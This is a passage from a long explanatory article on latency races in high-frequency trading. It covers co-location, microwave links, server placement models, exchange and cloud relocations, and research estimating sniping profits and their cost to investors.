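| Traders in sight of each other on an old trading floor | 0.1–0.2 µs | 0.2–0.5 s | a millionth or less |
| Person at a screen, New York to San Francisco | 40–80 ms | 0.2–0.5 s | 0.08–0.4 |
| Machines in one co-location hall | 0.5–2 µs | 14 ns–1 µs | 0.5–140 |
| Machines in Mahwah and Carteret | about 374 µs | 14 ns–1 µs | 370–27,000 |

When people traded by hand signal, the time light took to cross the ring made no difference, so they could stand anywhere around it. The fastest machines decide so quickly that distance matters even inside one hall, where getting a reply can take 140 times as long as making a decision.

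Cables of equal length cancel this effect among tenants but don't help anyone outside. Lockwood thinks a market is fairest when it operates at a single point, with the trading machines as close to it as possible. Borrill agrees that a single point is fair to those with equal access to it, but says it also makes nearness scarce. The exchange can then charge for that nearness.

With the cables equal, tenants compete on the speed of their equipment. When MacKenzie first asked traders in 2011 how quickly a machine could respond to a new price, they said five microseconds. Data released in September 2018 by Eurex, the large German futures exchange, showed a response time of 84 nanoseconds, about sixty times faster.

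These are reaction times, and a race is decided by the difference between two rivals' times. The latest published record of winning margins appears to be the one Aquilina and colleagues compiled from messages sent at the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Races there most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds. Reaction times of tens of nanoseconds suggest that today's margins are much smaller.

### The tower at Aurora

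Firms also need news from other markets, and cables of equal length inside the building don't make up for a badly placed radio dish. CME didn't let the microwave companies put dishes on the roof of the Aurora data centre, so they used towers several hundred metres away and ran fibre from there. According to MacKenzie, this delayed their signals by perhaps as much as a microsecond.

A company affiliated with Jump Trading, a leading high-frequency firm, paid $14 million for a field across the road from the data centre. In May 2017 Bloomberg published a photograph of the field, where two small antennas on a short pole faced a microwave tower. The antennas let the signal travel through the air almost to the building, leaving only tens of metres of fibre. The two other companies still competing for the fastest link soon built antennas close to the data centre too. MacKenzie writes that they had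 no alternative, because a microsecond was "the difference between success and failure".

Air saves about 1.7 nanoseconds for every metre of fibre it replaces, so saving a full microsecond would require replacing about 600 metres. The field was useful only because it was closer to the exchange's computers than anyone else's antenna. Jump reportedly planned to keep the small part it needed and resell the rest.

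Then a steel tower just over 100 metres tall went up inside the grounds of the data centre, at least 30 metres closer than any of the antennas outside. Replacing 30 metres of fibre with air saves about 50 nanoseconds, a substantial lead in a hall where the fastest machines respond in 84 nanoseconds. When MacKenzie visited in October 2018, the tower had no dishes yet, but he expected all three competitors to rent space on it at whatever price its owner asked. The competitors had heard that the cable into the building would be the same length for every dish, regardless of its position on the tower.

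The tower extended the principle of equal cables from the hall to the radio links. The most valuable position was now on a structure that the data centre's owner could rent to every trading firm, rather than in the field that Jump had bought for $14 million. Jump's rivals caught up, and the field lost much of its purpose within about two years.

TXSE has a related rule in Secaucus. A cable from its network must end in a tenant's cage and may not run directly to equipment on the roof. The guide doesn't explain why, but the rule stops a firm with a rooftop dish from bypassing the equal cables.

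### Why the servers aren't halfway

A firm that trades in both Chicago and New Jersey might seem better off with one computer located between the two. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2010), in *Relativistic statistical arbitrage*, argued for this placement just as traders were starting to build faster links. They considered two distant exchanges that trade closely related things, such as shares in one company listed in two countries. When the prices drift apart, a trader sells the more expensive one and buys the cheaper one, then reverses both trades once the gap closes.

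The trader's computer stands on the line between the exchanges, at a distance that light covers in time Δt from the first exchange and τ − Δt from the second. A price takes Δt to arrive from the first exchange, and the order takes another Δt to travel back, so the computer trades there on information that is 2Δt old. At the second exchange the information is 2(τ − Δt) old. The model assumes that each price, measured as a logarithm relative to its long-run level, decays back toward zero. If the computer last saw the prices at x and y, it can expect the gap when its orders arrive to be

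R = x·e^(−2aₓΔt) − y·e^(−2a_y(τ − Δt))

where aₓ and a_y are the speeds at which the two prices revert. The best location is the one that makes R largest. For rapid price swings of similar size in opposite directions, it is

Δt = τ × a_y / (aₓ + a_y)

If both prices revert equally fast, the best place for the computer is midway between the exchanges, which for Aurora and New Jersey is near Cleveland, Ohio. If the first price reverts three times as fast as the second, the computer should be a quarter of the way from the first exchange to the second, because the first exchange's information goes out of date sooner.

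Wissner-Gross and Freer mapped the best locations for every pair among 52 major exchanges. They had no measurements of how fast each price reverted, so they assumed the speed was proportional to how often shares changed hands in each market. Many of the locations were in the ocean, and they suggested that traders might one day put equipment there.

Traders have put their servers at the exchanges rather than between them. The documented installations between Chicago and New Jersey are towers that relay signals. This is mostly because, as the paper acknowledges, servers at the two exchanges could together carry out any strategy planned for a computer in the middle.

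If prices change in Aurora and Carteret at the same moment, a computer near Cleveland receives both changes 1.97 milliseconds later, and its orders reach the exchanges 3.93 milliseconds after the changes. By then, a server in Carteret has also received the Aurora change, and it has stored the Carteret price from the same moment. It has all the data that the Cleveland computer used and can apply the same rule just as the Cleveland orders arrive. A server in Aurora can do the same. Both servers also have almost four more milliseconds of local prices, which the Cleveland computer did not have when it sent its orders.

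| What starts the trade | Earliest order from servers at both exchanges | Earliest order from a computer at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| News at one exchange makes a quote stale at the other | 3.93 ms | 3.93 ms |
| Prices at both exchanges have to be compared | 3.93 ms | 3.93 ms |
| News at one exchange makes a quote stale there | almost at once | 3.93 ms |

These times assume that signals travel at the speed of light and that machines decide instantly. A machine at the midpoint is never faster than machines beside the exchanges, and it is much slower when the news is local.

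Wissner-Gross and Freer gave a different reason for preferring the middle. A trader with a server at each end may briefly have a large purchase at one exchange and an equally large sale at the other. The trader's overall risk is small, but neither exchange can see that immediately, so each may demand capital to cover a large one-sided bet. A computer in the middle sends both orders at once, and a trusted auditor beside it could certify to each exchange that the offsetting order is on its way. This argument applies only if exchanges adjust capital requirements from one millisecond to the next and would accept such certificates. The paper gives no example of one that does.

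The model also leaves out competing traders. The paper cites research in which the price gap between shares listed in two countries takes one to five days to halve. At that rate, the gap shrinks by less than one part in a million while a signal travels from Chicago to New Jersey and back, so a trader with no competitors could put the computer almost anywhere. When traders compete, the gap disappears within milliseconds because another trader closes it first. The risk of being beaten to a trade is greatest at the exchanges, where competitors have their computers.

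In the second half of the paper, the intermediate computers begin to trade with one another, turning their locations into a chain of new exchanges. Each exchange's price moves toward the latest prices it has received from its neighbours. If h is the distance between neighbours, a the speed of that adjustment and ω the frequency of a price swing, the swing travels only about h√(a/ω) before it fades. A swing a hundred times faster than the adjustment would fade within about a tenth of the distance to the next exchange. Fast traders could then profit only between neighbouring exchanges, and trading would spread out geographically. Exchanges that have opened or changed their legal home since then have instead concentrated trading in fewer places.

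### Texas exchanges in New Jersey

Three US share exchanges now have Texas in their names. TXSE presents itself as a new national exchange and planned to begin trading on 6 July 2026. NYSE Texas has its legal home in Dallas, and Nasdaq Texas is an older exchange, Nasdaq BX, that reincorporated in the state.

TXSE, NYSE Texas and Nasdaq Texas all match orders in New Jersey. TXSE's guide names a data centre in Secaucus as its primary site and Dallas as its backup. The exchange provides equal-length cables in Secaucus but not in Dallas, because traders don't regularly race at a site it uses only in emergencies. SEC notices confirm that NYSE Texas sells connections and services to tenants at Mahwah, where Borrill also places its matching engine. The Carteret location for Nasdaq Texas comes only from Borrill's list.

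According to Borrill, TXSE put its computers in New Jersey because that is "where the participants are". Trading firms already had servers in Secaucus and links to the other sites, so TXSE could gain customers there for the price of a few cables. In Dallas, it would have had to persuade every firm to equip a new hall, and even a signal traveling at the speed of light would have taken more than seven milliseconds to get there from New Jersey. Anyone splitting a purchase between TXSE and Nasdaq would have had to wait for both.

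Traders send their orders to a central market because it brings many buyers and sellers together to agree on a price. Borrill illustrates this old advantage with an example from Lockwood, in which a fisherman in Anchorage and a restaurant in New York both do better by trading through an exchange in Chicago. The fish take days to travel, so a few milliseconds make no difference to either of them. Only the race to reach the market first explains why traders put their machines within metres of it.

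### A cloud region built next door

Cloud customers usually don't need to care where their machines are. In 2021 CME Group agreed to move its markets to Google's cloud, and in late 2022 it privately asked some trading firms where it should put its data centre if it left Aurora. *High-frequency flap over CME’s Aurora data centre* (2023), a report in the trade publication Risk.net, describes fierce opposition from Chicago firms that had spent "small fortunes" on connecting to Aurora.

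In June 2024 the two companies announced that Google would build a private cloud region, a group of data centres reserved for this purpose, in Aurora. Bloomberg Law's *Google and CME to Build New Facility to Move Trading Into Cloud* (2024) reports that it will stand next to the existing data centre. According to CME Group's announcement (2024), the location lets clients keep their existing connections to other markets. Clients could install their own hardware or rent Google's, with equal latency to the exchange. The firms' objections probably influenced the choice of location, though neither company has said so.

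CME Group's *CME Globex on Google Cloud*, which the company last revised in July 2026, sets out the timetable:

| Date | Planned change |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2026 | Livestock futures and options move to Google's data centres in Dallas |
| Late 2027 to 2028 | The other futures markets move from the present data centre to the new region in Aurora, and livestock follows at the end |
| By the end of 2028 | CME Group decides where clients can install their own hardware in the long term |
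| 2029 | The last exchange software leaves the old data centre |

Until the markets have all moved, clients will be able to install their own machines only in the present hall in Aurora, which will offer the fastest access even to markets already in the new region. The long-term arrangement is less certain than it was in 2024. CME Group says it will continue to offer physical co-location, but it is now "evaluating" the planned new hall, which depends on demand. For firms that use ordinary processors, it expects machines rented from Google to be competitive with machines they own. Whether clients own or rent them, the machines will still be close to the matching engine.

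Nothing about Aurora makes it better for trading than another suburb. If CME had moved its engines 100 km away, the trading firms would have had to follow, and much of what they had spent on towers, antennas and land would have been wasted. That spending makes it costly to move the engines. Cattle and hog futures may be going to Dallas first partly because they have no close counterpart among the shares that trade in New Jersey, so their traders depend less on the links between Aurora and the east.

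### A computing centre in Finland

In January 2025 XTX Markets, a London trading firm, announced that it would spend more than €1 billion on up to five data centres in Kajaani, a town in northern Finland about 2,100 km from London (XTX Markets 2025). This is the firm's largest investment in computers. A signal from Kajaani takes more than 10 milliseconds to reach London through fibre, at least a thousand times as long as a typical race at the London Stock Exchange lasted.

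The computers in Kajaani train the machine-learning models that XTX uses to forecast the prices of more than 50,000 shares, bonds, currencies and other instruments. When XTX announced the project, it had more than 25,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of this work, and said its needs had outgrown the space it could lease. Cold air in Kajaani cools the machines without consuming water, and A-Team Insight, a trade publication, cites cheap electricity and tax incentives as further reasons for the choice. XTX had done this research on a supercomputer in Iceland, which is just as remote from the main exchanges.

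The first building is now running and can supply 22.5 megawatts to its computers. XTX plans to open a second building in 2027 and a third in 2028, according to ServerNews' *Квант-трейдеры XTX Markets запустили в Финляндии собственный ЦОД мощностью 22,5 МВт* (2026), a report on a Russian technology news site. The firm moved 717 petabytes of data into the first building in six weeks. However the data travelled, it moved at an average of about 1.6 terabits per second, nearly 5,000 times the capacity of the fastest microwave network of 2012. The huge amounts of data needed for training can arrive late, unlike the couple of bits needed for sniping, which have to arrive first.

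XTX still needs machines near the exchanges if it wants to react to them quickly. A job listing found by DatacenterDynamics suggests it has equipment in more than 50 data centres worldwide. The firm doesn't publish what those machines do, but another of its job advertisements, *HPC Infrastructure Support Engineer*, describes the Finnish cluster as the place where it does the research behind its trading algorithms. This is consistent with XTX developing its algorithms at a remote computing centre and trading from many small sites.

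The Texas exchanges and CME's cloud project both show that machines that place orders have to stay near the matching engine, but neither involves training. The evidence that training can happen far away is weaker and comes mainly from XTX, which makes its money from forecasts and may depend less on winning races than some of its rivals. Other trading firms are also buying computing power on this scale. ServerNews reports that Jane Street will pay the cloud company Crusoe about $13 billion over five years for access to advanced AI chips, more than twenty times the estimated cost of all the early fast links between Chicago and New Jersey. The report doesn't give the chips' location.

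A trained model also needs chips to run on, and running it may take far more computing than comparing two prices. In May 2026 CME Group's clients were invited to test Google's AI chips close to the exchange's matching engines in Dallas, according to FX News Group's *CME issues updates regarding CME Globex Migration to Google Cloud*. The tests were due to start in July and would help Google decide what to install in Aurora. A forecast of the price a minute ahead loses little value if it takes 10 milliseconds to arrive from Finland. But if a model forecasts the next tick and rivals are forecasting it too, the chips that run the model need to be in the hall, though the chips that trained it can stay in Kajaani.

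## Arbitrage between Chicago futures and New Jersey fund shares, 2005 to 2011

Trading firms paid for towers, land and cabinets because prices in Chicago and New Jersey repeatedly moved apart for a few milliseconds. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) measured these gaps and worked out who pays for the race to close them. They used data from the exchanges' direct feeds from 2005 to 2011 for the E-mini futures contract and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index.

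### Shorter gaps, unchanged profits

The prices of the Chicago futures and the New Jersey fund shares look like the same line on a chart of a day, an hour or a minute, but on a chart of a quarter of a second, one price jumps while the other does not move.

Budish and colleagues measured how closely the futures and fund share prices moved together by correlating their changes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the prices always moved together, and 0 that their movements were unrelated. In 2011 the median correlation was 0.10 for changes over the same 10 milliseconds and 0.008 for changes over the same millisecond. Some loss of correlation was unavoidable, because news from Aurora takes about four milliseconds to reach New Jersey. But the correlation was low even over 10 milliseconds, which was long enough for the fastest links of the time to carry the news.

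The researchers counted a gap as an opportunity if a trader could profit by buying at the offer price in one market and selling at the bid price in the other. They left out gaps that lasted less than four milliseconds, since no signal could have arrived in time to exploit them. They found about 800 opportunities a day, and a trader who won every race would have earned an average of about $75 million a year.

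The median duration of an arbitrage opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit stayed near 0.08 index points, or about $4 per futures contract. Faster trading did not reduce the number of opportunities, which rose and fell with market volatility.

The size of the price steps probably explains much of the steady profit. Futures prices moved in steps of 0.25 index points, and SPY moved in steps of one cent, equivalent to 0.1 points. If the bid-ask spread in each market was one step wide, a trader who reacted to a one-step move in the futures price gave up half of each spread, or 0.175 points in total. That leaves 0.075 points of the 0.25-point move, close to the measured median. Faster links don't change this calculation, so the number of opportunities is better evidence than the steady profit that racing did not use up the available profit.

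The $75 million is about a third of Laughlin and colleagues' rough annual estimate for SPY. They assumed that traders gained 2.5 cents a share, but 0.08 index points is only 0.8 cents a share, which could explain the whole difference. At $75 million a year, all the profit from this pair would have taken four years to cover the $300 million cost of Spread's cable, which microwave networks overtook in about two. The cable's customers must have expected to use it for other trades too. *A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate* (Budish, 2015) lists dozens of other pairs of closely linked prices, including gold futures and gold funds, and euro futures and the euro itself.

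### One quote and many snipers

Budish and colleagues built a model to explain why the prize persists. It has one share, one public signal of the share's value and N equally fast trading firms. The share could be SPY and the signal the futures price. One firm keeps an offer to buy and an offer to sell in the order book, and the other firms wait to snipe. Investors arrive at random and trade at the prices on offer. News also arrives at random, and all the firms see it at the same time.

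When news makes a quote stale, all N firms send a message at once and the exchange processes them in random order. The quoting firm therefore cancels in time with probability 1/N and trades at the stale price with probability (N − 1)/N.

Let R be the amount the quoting firm collects from investors in a day, which is half the spread on every share they trade. Let P be the day's prize, the total value of all the stale quotes in that day's races. On average, the firms earn:

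Quoting firm: R − P × (N − 1)/N

Each sniper: P/N

Any firm can choose either role. If quoting pays better than sniping, a sniper will start to quote at a slightly narrower spread and take over the business. If quoting pays worse, the quoting firm will widen its spread or give up. The spread therefore settles where the two roles pay equally:

R − P × (N − 1)/N = P/N

Adding P × (N − 1)/N to both sides gives

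R = P

The amount investors pay through the spread equals the whole prize, however many firms are racing.

In the full model, the size of the news varies. P is then the number of times news arrives in a day, multiplied by the chance that it moves the value by more than half the spread, by the average amount by which the move exceeds half the spread when it does, and by the number of shares on offer.

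In the earlier example, firm A offered 500 shares at a two-cent spread, and news that moved their value by three cents put $10 at stake. Suppose this happens 100 times a day, investors trade 100,000 shares a day and ten firms take part:

| Spread | Investors pay per day (R) | Prize per day (P) | Quoting firm earns | Each sniper earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $500 | $1,250 | −$625 | $125 |
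| 2 cents | $1,000 | $1,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 3 cents | $1,500 | $750 | $825 | $75 |

Only the two-cent spread is stable. At one cent the quoting firm loses money, and at three cents every sniper would rather be quoting. At two cents the quoting firm earns $1,000 from investors and loses $900 of it in 90 races, so it keeps $100, the same amount each sniper earns.

Sniping also reduces the number of shares firms are willing to offer. If A offered 1,000 shares instead of 500, it would lose twice as much in each race it lost, but it would not earn twice as much from investors, because many of them want only a few hundred shares. A would have to charge more for the second 500 or not offer them at all, so investors with large orders pay more.

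### The cost of speed

So far, speed has been free. Now suppose each firm pays c dollars a day for its links and cabinets, and a firm that doesn't pay loses every race. New firms join as long as they can earn more than c. They stop when a sniper's earnings just cover the cost:

P/N = c

Multiplying both sides by N gives P = N × c. Since R = P, it follows that

R = N × c

In this model, the amount investors pay through the spread equals the amount all the firms together spend on speed. Investors therefore pay for every tower and cabinet, and the firms make no profit after their costs.

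If speed costs each firm $100 a day in the example, ten firms take part and spend $1,000 in total, which is exactly what investors pay. If the cost falls to $50, 20 firms take part. Each sniper then wins five races a day instead of ten, and the quoting firm loses 95 instead of 90. The firms still spend $1,000 in total, and the spread is still two cents, so investors save nothing.

The firms' speed doesn't appear in any of these equations. If they all cut their reaction time from a millisecond to a microsecond, each gap would close sooner, but the winner would still collect all of it. The prize depends on how often and how far prices jump, and on how many shares are on offer. If news arrived 200 times a day instead of 100, the spread would widen to three cents and investors would pay $1,500. This fits the finding that arbitrage opportunities became more frequent in volatile markets.

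A new firm lowers the other firms' chances of profiting from a price jump but doesn't change the size of the jump, whereas in most industries competition for a profit tends to reduce it. To remove this profit, Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges stop processing orders one at a time and instead hold frequent batch auctions, which collect orders over a short interval and execute them together at one price.

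### The prisoner's dilemma

Aldridge describes the race between two firms as a prisoner's dilemma. If both firms could agree to stay slow, they would share the same prize and spend nothing on speed, but each does better by competing, whatever the other does.

Suppose the spread stays at two cents, the prize is $1,000 a day and speed costs each firm $400 a day:

| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
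|---|---|---|
| **Firm stays slow** | Firm earns $500, rival earns $500 | Firm earns $0, rival earns $600 |
| **Firm buys speed** | Firm earns $600, rival earns $0 | Firm earns $100, rival earns $100 |

If the rival stays slow, buying speed raises the firm's earnings from $500 to $600 a day. If the rival buys speed, buying it too raises the firm's earnings from nothing to $100. Both firms therefore buy speed, and each earns $100 a day instead of the $500 it would earn if both stayed slow. They face the same choice again when a faster technology appears, as firms that had already paid for Spread's cable did when the first microwave networks opened.

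Investors pay $1,000 in all four cases. A truce would save the firms the cost of the equipment but would not narrow the spread, because whoever arrived first would still take the stale quotes. The race costs society the labour and equipment that go into it. The wider spread is mainly a transfer from investors to trading firms, which the firms then spend on the race.

### What nearness is worth, and to whom

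In the ten-firm example, each firm pays $100 a day to be as close to the exchange as its rivals. If the exchange added 10 milliseconds to every connection, the share price would respond 10 milliseconds later, and each firm would still pay $100 a day to keep up. If nine firms closed, the last one would have no reason to pay, because nobody would be left to snipe its quotes. The price of a place near the matching engine therefore measures the value of beating a rival, and it can be high even if nobody else benefits from getting the news sooner.

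In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) distinguished discovery, which uncovers something that might otherwise stay hidden, from foreknowledge, which means learning early what everyone will soon know anyway. Sniping depends on foreknowledge that lasts only a very short time.

His example is a community of identical people who own corn. Next year each will have 200 units if the weather is good and 80 if it is bad. They can trade claims to next year's corn that pay out in only one kind of weather. A claim to one unit costs 0.3 units of today's corn if it pays in good weather and 0.5 if it pays in bad.

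One person secretly learns that the weather will be good. She sells her claims to 80 bad-weather units, which she knows are worthless, for 40 units of today's corn. She trades that corn for about 133 more good-weather units, which gives her 333 instead of 200. If everyone had learned the forecast at the same time, nobody would have bought the bad-weather claims, and everyone would have ended up with 200 units. The community as a whole should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, although it is worth a lot to one person who hears it first.

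A public forecast does have social value if people can act on it in ways other than trading. In a second version, each person can invest one unit of today's corn to produce 2.5 more units next year, but must choose in advance whether the extra corn will come in good weather or bad. A public forecast helps everyone choose the right investment. But Hirshleifer found that foreknowledge was worth far more to a person who had it privately than when everyone had it, so people would still spend too much on getting it.

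By this test, faster price adjustment matters only if it would lead someone outside the race to act differently. Share prices guide real investment because they affect which companies can raise money. But it is hard to think of a factory or a loan that depends on SPY reaching the right price five milliseconds earlier. The news in these races is also already public, and Budish argues that such information should get into prices "for free".

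### Do faster traders make prices more accurate?

Defenders of high-frequency trading reply that accurate prices benefit everyone, and that someone has to be paid to correct them. *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2013) provides good evidence for part of this. It covers 26 high-frequency firms' trading in 120 US shares during 2008 and 2009. Overall, the firms bought before lasting price rises, sold before lasting falls and traded against temporary pricing errors, even on the most volatile days.

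The firms' information helped predict prices only over the next three or four seconds. The researchers write that if it would soon have become public anyway, the benefit to society may be small, or even negative after counting the costs to slower traders. They add that somebody has to work such information into prices, and that it isn't clear who would if the high-frequency firms were gone.

Three seconds is also hundreds of times longer than the price gaps between Chicago futures and New Jersey fund shares lasted in 2011. A firm might improve prices by working out what a change in the order book means, but that would not show that moving to a link a few microseconds faster improves them much.

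Faster arbitrage can make prices more accurate but trading more expensive. Foucault, Kozhan and Tham (2017), in *Toxic Arbitrage*, studied trading between dollars, euros and pounds on a Reuters platform in 2003 and 2004. When the three exchange rates don't match, a trader can change dollars into euros, euros into pounds and pounds back into dollars, and end up with more dollars. The researchers found about 172,000 such opportunities.

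"Toxic Arbitrage" classifies an opportunity as toxic if it arose because one exchange rate had adjusted to news and another had not, which left a dealer with a stale quote. About 48% of the opportunities were toxic. The rest arose when a burst of buying or selling temporarily pushed a rate out of line. Trading against a temporary move benefits both the arbitrageur and the dealer, who wants someone to take the other side of the trade.

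In July 2003, Reuters began to let traders' programs send orders automatically, which mainly helped the arbitrageurs. The average opportunity became about 115 milliseconds, or 6.7%, shorter. The researchers used the change to estimate how faster arbitrage affects the spread. On average, arbitrageurs traded on about two thirds of toxic opportunities before a dealer corrected the price. A 1% increase in the likelihood that an arbitrageur got there first widened the spread by between 2.3% and 5%, depending on the currencies, and cost people trading the three pairs a total of about $131,000 a day.

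Foucault and colleagues also found that arbitrage opportunities ended sooner on days when more of them were toxic, because dealers hurried to update their quotes. Short gaps can therefore reflect dealers' worry about sniping as well as accurate prices.

It isn't certain either that the arbitrageurs made prices more accurate. *Spot Arbitrage in FX Market and Algorithmic Trading* (Mahmoodzadeh and Tseng, 2017) found that algorithmic traders in the currency market did not make prices more efficient by exploiting mismatched rates. Competition among algorithms that offered quotes created some of the mismatches, but their market making prevented others, which is why mismatches became less common overall.

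### How realistic the model is

The assumption that news is purely public fits a jump in the futures price well, since the exchange sends the price to every subscriber, but it fits other kinds of information less well. Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency firms' orders helped to predict the next price change even after accounting for the balance of buy and sell offers in the book, which anyone could see. Some of the firms' profit may therefore come from better analysis. As in the currency study, some of the gaps between the E-mini and SPY could also have come from temporary buying or selling. If so, quoting firms lost less to sniping than the $75 million suggests.

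Brogaard and colleagues also found that high-frequency firms offered more quotes than they took just after economic announcements. This fits the model, in which the quoting firm is as fast as the snipers. But it means that not all high-frequency firms can be treated as snipers, and that much of their spending on speed may be to protect their own quotes from being sniped.

Firms also differ, and total spending on speed equals the prize only if every firm can buy the same speed at the same price. In the work on trading profits described earlier, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues found large differences in performance between faster and slower firms. If one firm in the ten-firm example pays $40 a day for the same speed that costs the others $100, it keeps a profit of $60. The ten firms spend $940 in total, while investors still pay $1,000. A firm with a lasting lead over all its rivals could keep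 much more.

The model also leaves out every other reason for a spread, such as the cost of running a trading firm, the risk of trading with someone who has private information, and the exchange's minimum price step. In *From the comments, on high frequency trading* (2013), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, a high-frequency trader argued that the minimum price step costs investors more than the speed race does. He accepted that the race was wasteful and tried to put an upper limit on the waste. Firms had recently spent about $500 million on links between Chicago and New York. He assumed that they would have to replace these links every year and would spend another $500 million a year on speed within individual markets, for a total of $1 billion a year.

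He divided that by the value of US share trading and got about 0.0045 cents per dollar traded, or 0.16 cents on one Microsoft share. (He gives the value of trading as $24 quadrillion a year, but his result requires roughly $24 trillion.) By his estimate, the rule that prices must move in whole cents cost investors about half a cent a share, three times as much.

The comparison is a useful check on the scale of the problem, though it comes from someone who made his living in the latency race. His cost estimate is probably too high because it assumes that every link is replaced each year. But he counts only what firms spend on speed, which leaves out any arbitrage profit the faster firms keep.

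## Races recorded at the London Stock Exchange

The estimate of $75 million a year for arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY covers one pair of prices out of dozens. It also counts gaps that a fast trader could have exploited, without showing who tried. Aquilina and colleagues instead obtained a complete record of messages from the London Stock Exchange and searched it for races, whatever news had set them off.

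### How failed messages reveal a race

Researchers usually study the data feed that exchanges sell, which lists every change to the order book. Suppose firms B and C both try to accept A's stale offer while A tries to withdraw it, and B's order arrives first. The feed shows that someone bought A's shares. It would look the same if B had acted alone, because C's order expires without entering the book and A's cancellation arrives too late to change it.

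The exchange does reply to the losers, however, telling C that its order has expired and A that its cancellation came too late. Those replies let a researcher see that three firms tried to act on the same quote at the same moment.

The Financial Conduct Authority, a British markets regulator, used its legal powers to get the messages from the London Stock Exchange. They cover all the shares in the FTSE 350, an index of the 350 largest UK companies, from 17 August to 16 October 2015. After dropping one day with corrupted data, the researchers had 43 trading days and about 2.2 billion messages. A device outside the exchange's firewall timestamped each message using a single clock. A message has left the trader's control by then, so its timestamp already reflects the effect of the firm's spending on speed.

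### What counts as a race

Aquilina and colleagues count a group of messages as a race if it meets four conditions:

1. At least two participants act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the order book.
2. At least one of them is trying to trade. The others may be trying to trade or to cancel.
3. At least one succeeds and at least one fails.
4. They all act at the same time.

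No two messages arrive at exactly the same instant, so for the last condition the researchers require the second message to arrive too soon for its sender to have been reacting to the first. They calculate this limit, which they call the information horizon, by adding the time the exchange took to process and report the first message (typically 150 microseconds) to the fastest reaction they observed from any trader (29 microseconds). The limit averages about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500 microseconds because after that long the second sender might have been responding to other news.

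Coincidence explains almost none of the races. A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, receives slightly more than one message a second that could be part of a race. If these messages arrived at random, two would fall within 200 microseconds of each other on the same side of the book about 1.4 times a day, but the researchers found an average of 537 races a day.

### Six firms and everyone else

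Each FTSE 100 share had about one race a minute, while the 250 smaller companies in the sample averaged 70 races a day. The winning margin is the time between the first message that succeeded and the first that failed. The most common margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. All the races in one FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of its trading by value.

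Six firms won 82% of the races in FTSE 100 shares, and the same six sent the first losing message in about 85% of those races. This fits the theory that equally fast firms win by luck and slower ones hardly compete.

The London races were more one-sided than the basic theory suggests, because few firms tried to withdraw their quotes. An average race had about three attempts to trade and only 0.4 attempts to cancel, and a successful cancellation decided one race in ten. The top six firms took about 80% of the shares that changed hands in races but had supplied only 42% of them. The slower firms that supplied the rest tried to cancel during the race about 8% of the time when their quotes were at stake, compared with 35% for the top six. The researchers' best guess is that by the time a slower firm works out that its quote is stale, it has already heard that someone took the quote.

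### When the later message wins

In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the losing one. The time a gateway takes to pass on a message varies a little, so if two messages reach different gateways at nearly the same moment, the later one can get through first. Aquilina and colleagues compare this to happening to choose a faster queue at a supermarket. They found no sign that firms send the same order through several gateways to improve their chances, probably because the exchange would notice.

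This randomness limits what a very small lead is worth. As an invented example, suppose each gateway adds a delay of between 0 and 10 microseconds, with every value equally likely. A message that arrives L microseconds ahead of its only rival then wins with probability

1 − (10 − L)² / 200

| Lead on arrival | Chance of winning with random delay | Chance of winning without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
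| 10 nanoseconds | 50.1% | 100% |
| 1 microsecond | 59.5% | 100% |
| 5 microseconds | 87.5% | 100% |
| 10 microseconds | 100% | 100% |

A firm that turns a tie into a 10-nanosecond lead doubles its winnings if there is no random delay, but with the delay, the same lead adds a tenth of a percentage point to its chances of winning. The firm would still pay to be microseconds faster, but would have little reason to pay for a gain of nanoseconds. An exchange that sorts orders by nanosecond timestamps applied at the edge of its network, as in the design John Lockwood described, removes the randomness and makes a lead of nanoseconds valuable again.

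### Two pounds a race

To value a race, the researchers compare the price in the race with the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices ten seconds later. They multiply the difference by the number of shares on offer when the race began. If 100 shares were on offer at £10.00 and the midpoint ten seconds later was £10.02, the race was worth £2.

The average race in a FTSE 100 share was worth £1.95, or about half the minimum price step on each share. The median was zero, one race in ten was worth about £8 or more, and 29% of races across the whole sample showed a loss after ten seconds. Snipers in London were therefore making a good bet many times a day, whereas firm B's $10 profit was certain.

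Small prizes add up over many races:

£2 × 537 races × 100 companies = £107,400 a day

£107,400 × 252 trading days = £27.1 million a year

The researchers' own total for FTSE 100 shares is £105,734 a day, or £26.6 million over the same number of days. The difference is mostly rounding. Including the 250 smaller companies raises the total to £132,378 a day, or about £33 million a year. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the annual total for the whole UK share market at about £60 million, because the same shares also trade on other exchanges. They did not observe races on those exchanges and assumed they would follow the London pattern.

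### What the races cost investors

The researchers define the latency arbitrage tax as the profit from races divided by the value of trading. It was 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading. As a share of only the trading outside races, where investors pay the wider spread, it was 0.53 basis points, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade.

The tax looks larger beside the other costs of trading. The effective spread is the difference between the price a trader gets and the midpoint at that moment, and it averaged about 3.2 basis points. If races ended, firms that quote prices would no longer have to recover their losses from sniping, so the spread could fall by

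0.53 / 3.2 = 17%

This calculation assumes that competition would pass the whole saving on to investors. It also leaves out brokers' commissions and other fees. The researchers conclude that households needn't worry about the tax when planning for retirement, but that a 17% saving would matter to large investors.

### How long is "the same time"?

The results depend heavily on how far apart two messages can be and still count as part of the same race:

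| Longest gap allowed | Races per FTSE 100 share per day | Share of FTSE 350 trading in races | Fall in trading costs without races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 µs | 297 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 µs | 389 | 13% | 9% |
| Information horizon (about 200 µs) | 537 | 21% | 17% |
| 500 µs | 720 | 35% | 28% |
| 1 ms | 768 | 40% | 35% |
| 3 ms | 800 | 44% | 42% |

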